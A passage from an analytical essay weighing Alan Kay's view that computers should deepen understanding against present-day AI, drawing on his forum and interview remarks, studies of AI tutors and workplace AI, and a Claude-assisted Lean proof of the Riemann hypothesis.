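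Playground does well on the tests that SimCity fails, since the children wrote the rules themselves. The newspaper is harder to defend because its owner doesn't watch it choose the stories. Kay said that it matched them against what the owner had asked for and "what it thought you wanted", which falls short of his hope that people would learn to compare many points of view. He could answer that finding the articles is only preparation, like Licklider's plotting of graphs, and that the owner still has to read and think about them. That answer is weaker for a child who has never seen another newspaper than for someone who knows roughly what the agent may have left out. Kay's principles therefore allow intelligent machines as helpers and as things to study, but give him reason to object when a machine does the thinking that its user needs to learn.

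### What people want

Kay's standard seems to put his judgement of what is good for people above their own. He met this complaint in 2016 when he answered questions on the forum Hacker News, as alankay, in *Alan Kay has agreed to do an AMA today*. He said that children in a world of plenty must learn to resist "the cravings of genetics", and that they might otherwise "lose the 21st century". One user found this rather belittling to the younger generation. Another said that parents had worried about each new technology and that children always adapt. A third asked who it was a problem for, and why.

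Kay thinks part of the problem is that people adapt so easily. Drawing on the media critic Neil Postman, he argued that we get used to our surroundings without noticing and end up with a "new normal". A craving for sugar was useful when sugar was scarce, but became harmful once companies could load food with it. He thinks companies have done something similar with our cravings for news, novelty and surprise. If so, leaving people to their preferences is not neutral, because companies are already working to shape those preferences for profit.

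This reply is fair, but it doesn't show that Kay knows better. In his 2017 emails, Kay wrote that marketers cater to what people want, while educators deal with "what they think people *need*". The word "think" matters because educators can be wrong. He credited the educator Maria Montessori with a way to reduce the conflict between the two. Children already want to become fluent in their surroundings, so adults can put what children need into those surroundings. They then need less pushing, but an adult still chooses what goes in.

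His better defence is probably in his complaint about SimCity. He wanted children to be able to change any rule they found, including his own, rather than have Maxis replace its rule about police with one he preferred. In 2013 he similarly said that the aim of education was to produce citizens who can reconcile different points of view. This is still paternalism, but it leaves people better able to reject the advice. It is also easier to justify for children than for adults, and Kay hasn't always limited it to children. He told the Hacker News users that any technology invented after television should have to carry a Surgeon General's warning.

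The other objection is that most people use computers to get something done. Someone filling in a tax return may not want to understand tax law, and it isn't obvious why they should. Kay's replies tend to restate the value of learning. On Hacker News, alankay said that he liked arts that require learning by the beholder, "not just bones tossed at puppies". Kay (1996), in *Revealing the Elephant*, calls understanding "a manner of traveling" in which the journey is its own reward. These remarks will appeal to people who already enjoy learning. His 1977 rule is more useful here, because most people don't want to be engaged in filling in a tax return, and under that rule they could automate it.

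His forecast that non-experts would have to program has also held up badly, since billions of people now get lasting use from computers without programming them. The best evidence on his side is VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, which his own group failed to think of. It sold to people who wanted results, but they could also see their assumptions, change a number or a formula, and watch the consequences. In the 1990 interview, Kay recalled that people at PARC greeted it with admiration and shock. So people who want results sometimes also want to understand the model behind them, though VisiCalc's buyers had a reason to care about their models that someone filling in a tax return may not have.

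Kay could still argue that we all lose something if most people get their results without understanding. He often cites Thomas Jefferson's view that a republic depends on educated citizens, which implies that it isn't enough for a minority to think well. But he also said in 1990 that a critical mass had been enough for the printed book to transform civilisation. Most people can safely go on wanting results if a critical mass is enough for computers too, but Kay needs nearly everyone to learn if Jefferson was right. By Kay's own account, the book never achieved that.

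## How does Kay judge present-day AI, and does his standard hold up?

Kay's argument seems to require a judgment of today's AI systems, which will write a child's essay or a programmer's code on request. But his remarks on AI are scattered, and the fullest date from 2016 or soon after, before these systems existed. He describes general worries about AI, and we have to work out for ourselves how they apply to a particular system.

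### What Kay has said

OpenAI's launch announcement of December 2015, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015), lists Kay as one of five advisers. The listing is little evidence of his influence, so it would be a mistake to treat OpenAI's later products as applications of his ideas.

In the 2016 Hacker News session, someone asked whether machine learning would change how we program computers, and Kay replied, "Too large a subject -- sorry!" He said more about a user's proposal for a programming language that would converse with the programmer. If told to double x, it might ask whether to multiply a number by two or write the letter twice. Kay was willing to discuss the idea, but warned that the process, taken far enough, "starts resembling prayer to a deity". He added that people can state all of mathematics in ordinary language, but their attempts to make it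 less ambiguous led to conventions that everyone has to learn.

Present-day coding agents do much of what that user wanted, and the comparison with prayer identifies a real problem with them. Someone who can't read the code can only ask for it and, if the result is wrong, ask again in different words. Another user doubted that ordinary language would become the main way of using AI. Kay answered, "Talked to a lawyer recently?", and said that engineers often build a model to find out what they are trying to make. His point about models counts partly in favour of coding agents, since they make it easy for people to build a rough version and find out that they wanted the wrong thing.

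Kay also thought the field was too interested in data. He asked what data could mean without an interpreter, and said the goal was "Big Meaning" rather than "Big Data". Rich Hickey, who designed the programming language Clojure, disagreed. He argued that a seismometer records numbers without interpreting them, and that somebody else can later work out from them that an earthquake is coming. Hickey's argument looks stronger now than it did in 2016, because language models have learned most of what they can do from text that came without an interpreter.

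Kay's most direct statement on AI is in an email interview with FactorDaily, an Indian technology publication. He was 76 at the time, so the interview dates from 2016 or 2017. He compared the question of intelligence with the older question of whether life is a special arrangement of simple elements or needs something non-physical. Life seems to be a special arrangement, and he expected the same to be true of intelligence. So he doesn't think machines are incapable of thought.

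He did think that people might build such machines carelessly. He wrote that playing with the "meta-systems of thought" without enough thought was "likely to be quite dangerous in many respects", and compared this to interfering with the meta-systems of life. He also distinguished human minds from superior human thinking, which he attributed mostly to inventions such as science and the learning they require. Machines might reproduce some of that thinking without having human-type minds. But for people and machines to understand each other, researchers would first have to discover how important parts of the human mind work, and he thought few of them were interested. FactorDaily adds in a parenthesis in the interview that Kay advised OpenAI. Kay himself praised Altman's YC Research for the quality of its funding.

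In July 2025, Kay returned to wisdom and power in a letter for young creators, the Steve Jobs Archive's *I was asked, “What advice would you give a young creator?”*. He wrote that people who make new things have a duty to help society understand the implications, and that he should have put at least ten times as much effort into this himself. He wanted technology to be "safe enough", meaning that people and their machines together should be stable enough to make progress without giving up adventure. He said creators should ask "Should we?" as well as "Can we?" The letter doesn't mention AI, but it readily brings AI to mind. Kay also spoke with The Generalist that month, on topics including how much help is too much, a story of Minsky's about a military robot, and wisdom versus intelligence.

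Together with the tests drawn from his complaint about SimCity, these remarks come down to two questions about any AI system:

- Does the person understand more afterwards?
- Can the person inspect and change what the machine did?

Kay hasn't proposed these two questions as a test for AI, and the verdicts that follow are not his. The questions can also have different answers. For example, a student might be able to inspect every line of a worked solution and still learn nothing from it.

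### Practice with and without a tutor

The first question is easiest to study in schools. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised problems and sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbooks, some had GPT Base, which was much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others had GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor used the same underlying model, but teachers had supplied it with solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer.

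During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had practised without AI, and the GPT Tutor students did about as well as that group.

The GPT Base result probably wouldn't surprise Kay. The students got help with the part of the work they were there to learn, so they learned less. The GPT Tutor result is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that careful design is enough, because students did much better in practice but not measurably better in the exam. Students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

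The experiment took place at one school in 2023, with exams straight after the practice, so we can't tell from it what a year with a better tutor would do. A more encouraging result comes from a Harvard physics course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that students learned more in less time from a purpose-built AI tutor than from a well-taught class. So AI help can pass Kay's first test, but we can't judge whether it has from the work students do while they have that help.

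### Professionals at work

Adults at work usually want a result, and studies of them usually measure results. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble real product-development problems and randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Pairs without AI produced proposals 0.24 standard deviations better than those of individuals without AI, and individuals with AI produced proposals 0.37 standard deviations better. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used AI.

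This looks like the augmentation Engelbart hoped for, since people could deal with parts of a problem that were previously beyond them. But suppose a marketing manager submits a good proposal involving a new surfactant. She may have learned some chemistry from the exchange, or she may have copied a paragraph she couldn't defend to a chemist. We can't tell which from the quality of the proposal. To apply Kay's standard, the researchers would have had to give her a second problem without the AI.

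Software developers have an advantage on the second question because coding agents write source code that a person can read and edit. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) imagine a world without open-source software, where companies trained agents to produce only compiled programs, which are practically unreadable. They think programmers would have found this dystopian, and that such agents would have replaced them instead of amplifying their abilities. The agents in both worlds might be equally good at making software that works, but in ours a programmer can find the rule that sets a price, see that it is wrong and fix it.

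Programmers may not read an agent's code even when they can. An agent can write more in an afternoon than a programmer can carefully read in a week, and if the tests pass, the programmer has little immediate reason to try. In 2016, Kay said that development environments should help programmers think, then added, "but what if most programmers don't want to think?"

### The Riemann hypothesis

Research mathematics is a harder case, because the people doing it certainly want to think. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced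 me near the finish line".

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November.

In principle, the proof does very well on Kay's second question. It hides no steps, and anyone can replace one and have a computer check whether the argument still holds. SimCity's players could do nothing like this with the game's rule about police. In practice, nobody is going to read the proof from beginning to end, because at forty lines to a page the short version would fill about 1,900 pages and the first version about 425,000.

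People learned that the hypothesis is true, and so are the many theorems that mathematicians had already proved by assuming it. That is a lot of knowledge, but it isn't the same as understanding why the hypothesis holds. A reasonable sign of understanding would be a mathematician using an idea from the proof on a different problem without Claude's help. The proof is about two weeks old, so it is too early to expect this. Alpöge presumably understood the approach while guiding it, and can study the rest now. A student who hands in a chatbot's answer could also study it later, but has much less reason to.

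If nobody ever extracts a usable idea from the proof, Kay's standard would count it as a poor use of a computer, which seems too harsh. The answer to a homework problem is worth almost nothing apart from what the student learns by finding it, but people had wanted to know for more than 160 years whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. The standard works well when a task is mainly meant to benefit the person doing it. It needs an addition when other people want the result itself, such as a proof or a new drug. One could then say that the proof was a large success as automation, and that its value as augmentation depends on what mathematicians now do with it.

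### Whether the distinction survives

One might object that augmentation always involves automating something, such as Licklider's plotting of graphs. If so, it isn't clear what Kay is asking designers to prefer.

Kay can reply with his 1977 rule, which is to automate the materials and leave people the work they are engaged in. But whether a task counts as materials or work depends on who is doing it. Statistics are materials for a chemist who needs a quick statistical test, but they are the work for a statistics student.

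Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, offers terms that fit this better than a simple choice between augmentation and automation. Guest treats AI as a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to perform human cognitive labour to some extent. This is broad enough to include an abacus, or the alarm clock that did the job of the knocker-upper, a person paid to wake workers. Guest considers the relationship beneficial when it enhances human cognitive labour, neutral when it replaces that labour, and harmful when it displaces it.

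Guest's terms have the advantage that the same machine can fall into different categories. GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model, but GPT Base seems to have displaced some of the students' thinking and GPT Tutor did not. The disadvantage is that displacement is harmful by definition, so we can't call something displacement until we know that it did harm. This makes the terms more useful for describing the results of an experiment than for helping a designer predict them.

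### Whether the partnership was only a stage

Licklider conceded in 1960 that machines might eventually do the thinking alone. Andrej Karpathy (2023), a founding member of OpenAI, reads him in the notes *Licklider 1960* as saying that intelligence augmentation may be a transitional period before full automation, but one long enough to be worth thinking about. Karpathy thinks Licklider was right that the period would be long. For more than six decades, computers did the busy work and people did the thinking, and computers began to make progress on general thinking only in the year or so before Karpathy wrote.

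If the stage is now ending, Kay may be defending an arrangement that made sense only while machines were weak. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. It combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped when the person was better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. Results were also worse for making decisions than for creating content. The experiments mostly used older systems, but better AI would outperform people more often, and so create more of the cases where combining the two hurt.

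This is a serious problem for Licklider's argument, which was about getting better results, but much less of one for Kay's. We teach children arithmetic, although calculators are better at it, because we want them to notice when a bill or a government statistic makes no sense. Someone still has to decide what to ask a machine for and whether to act on the answer. If Kay is right that people need wisdom to match their power, stronger machines make understanding more important, even when it doesn't improve the output.

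This reply, though, turns augmentation from a way of getting more done into something more like education, which people have to pay for separately. It also assumes that people themselves must have the wisdom. A capable enough machine might give its owners better advice about how to use power than they could work out alone, and Kay would then have to explain why they should understand the advice and not just follow it. His best answer is probably that people who can't judge advice can't tell whether an adviser is wise or only sounds wise.

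Past forecasts are a reason for caution about predicting when the stage will end. Licklider thought usable speech recognition might take five years, and by Karpathy's reckoning it took 62. Karpathy also remarks that "20 years away" tends to mean the forecaster has no idea. But advances can also come sooner than forecast, and he was writing less than three years before the Riemann proof.

### What the market pays for

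Even if augmentation is possible and desirable, companies may not build it. A firm that automates a job saves a salary, while the benefits of an employee's deeper understanding are hard to measure and may go to her next employer. Kay recognizes this problem, and told FactorDaily that start-ups are a poor place for research partly because they have a customer "who is not expected to do much if any learning". He said that if human beings need wisdom that exceeds their powers, then most money-making goals will miss what is needed.

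Unger and Narayanan are more hopeful. They accept that automation is sometimes good and that people sometimes oppose it out of narrow self-interest, but they reject the idea that AI has an internal logic that leads only to automation. They think that research leans towards automation partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science, and that both can change. They also report that a small but growing number of businesses have become interested in collaboration after disappointing attempts to automate.

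Their proposals are close to what Kay asks of software. They want "white box agents" that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, so that a person can step in at an intermediate stage. They also want agents fast enough to work with in real time. They point out that if a colleague leaves the room for 20 minutes whenever you ask a question, you are at best delegating to him. Licklider made much the same complaint about the computing services of 1960.

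White-box agents would need records of how people do their work, which programmers have in abundance but lawyers and doctors mostly lack. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records to automate the same jobs. A detailed account of how a lawyer drafts a contract could train an agent that shows its reasoning to lawyers, or one that replaces them. Which kind gets built therefore also depends on what buyers ask for.

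Buyers sometimes ask for control, as VisiCalc's did, and programmers want code they can edit. Buyers seem less likely to ask for understanding. The students with GPT Base had better practice scores and did not think they had learned less, so as buyers they would have had no reason to choose a different product. A company trying to sell them more understanding would first have had to persuade them that they lacked it.
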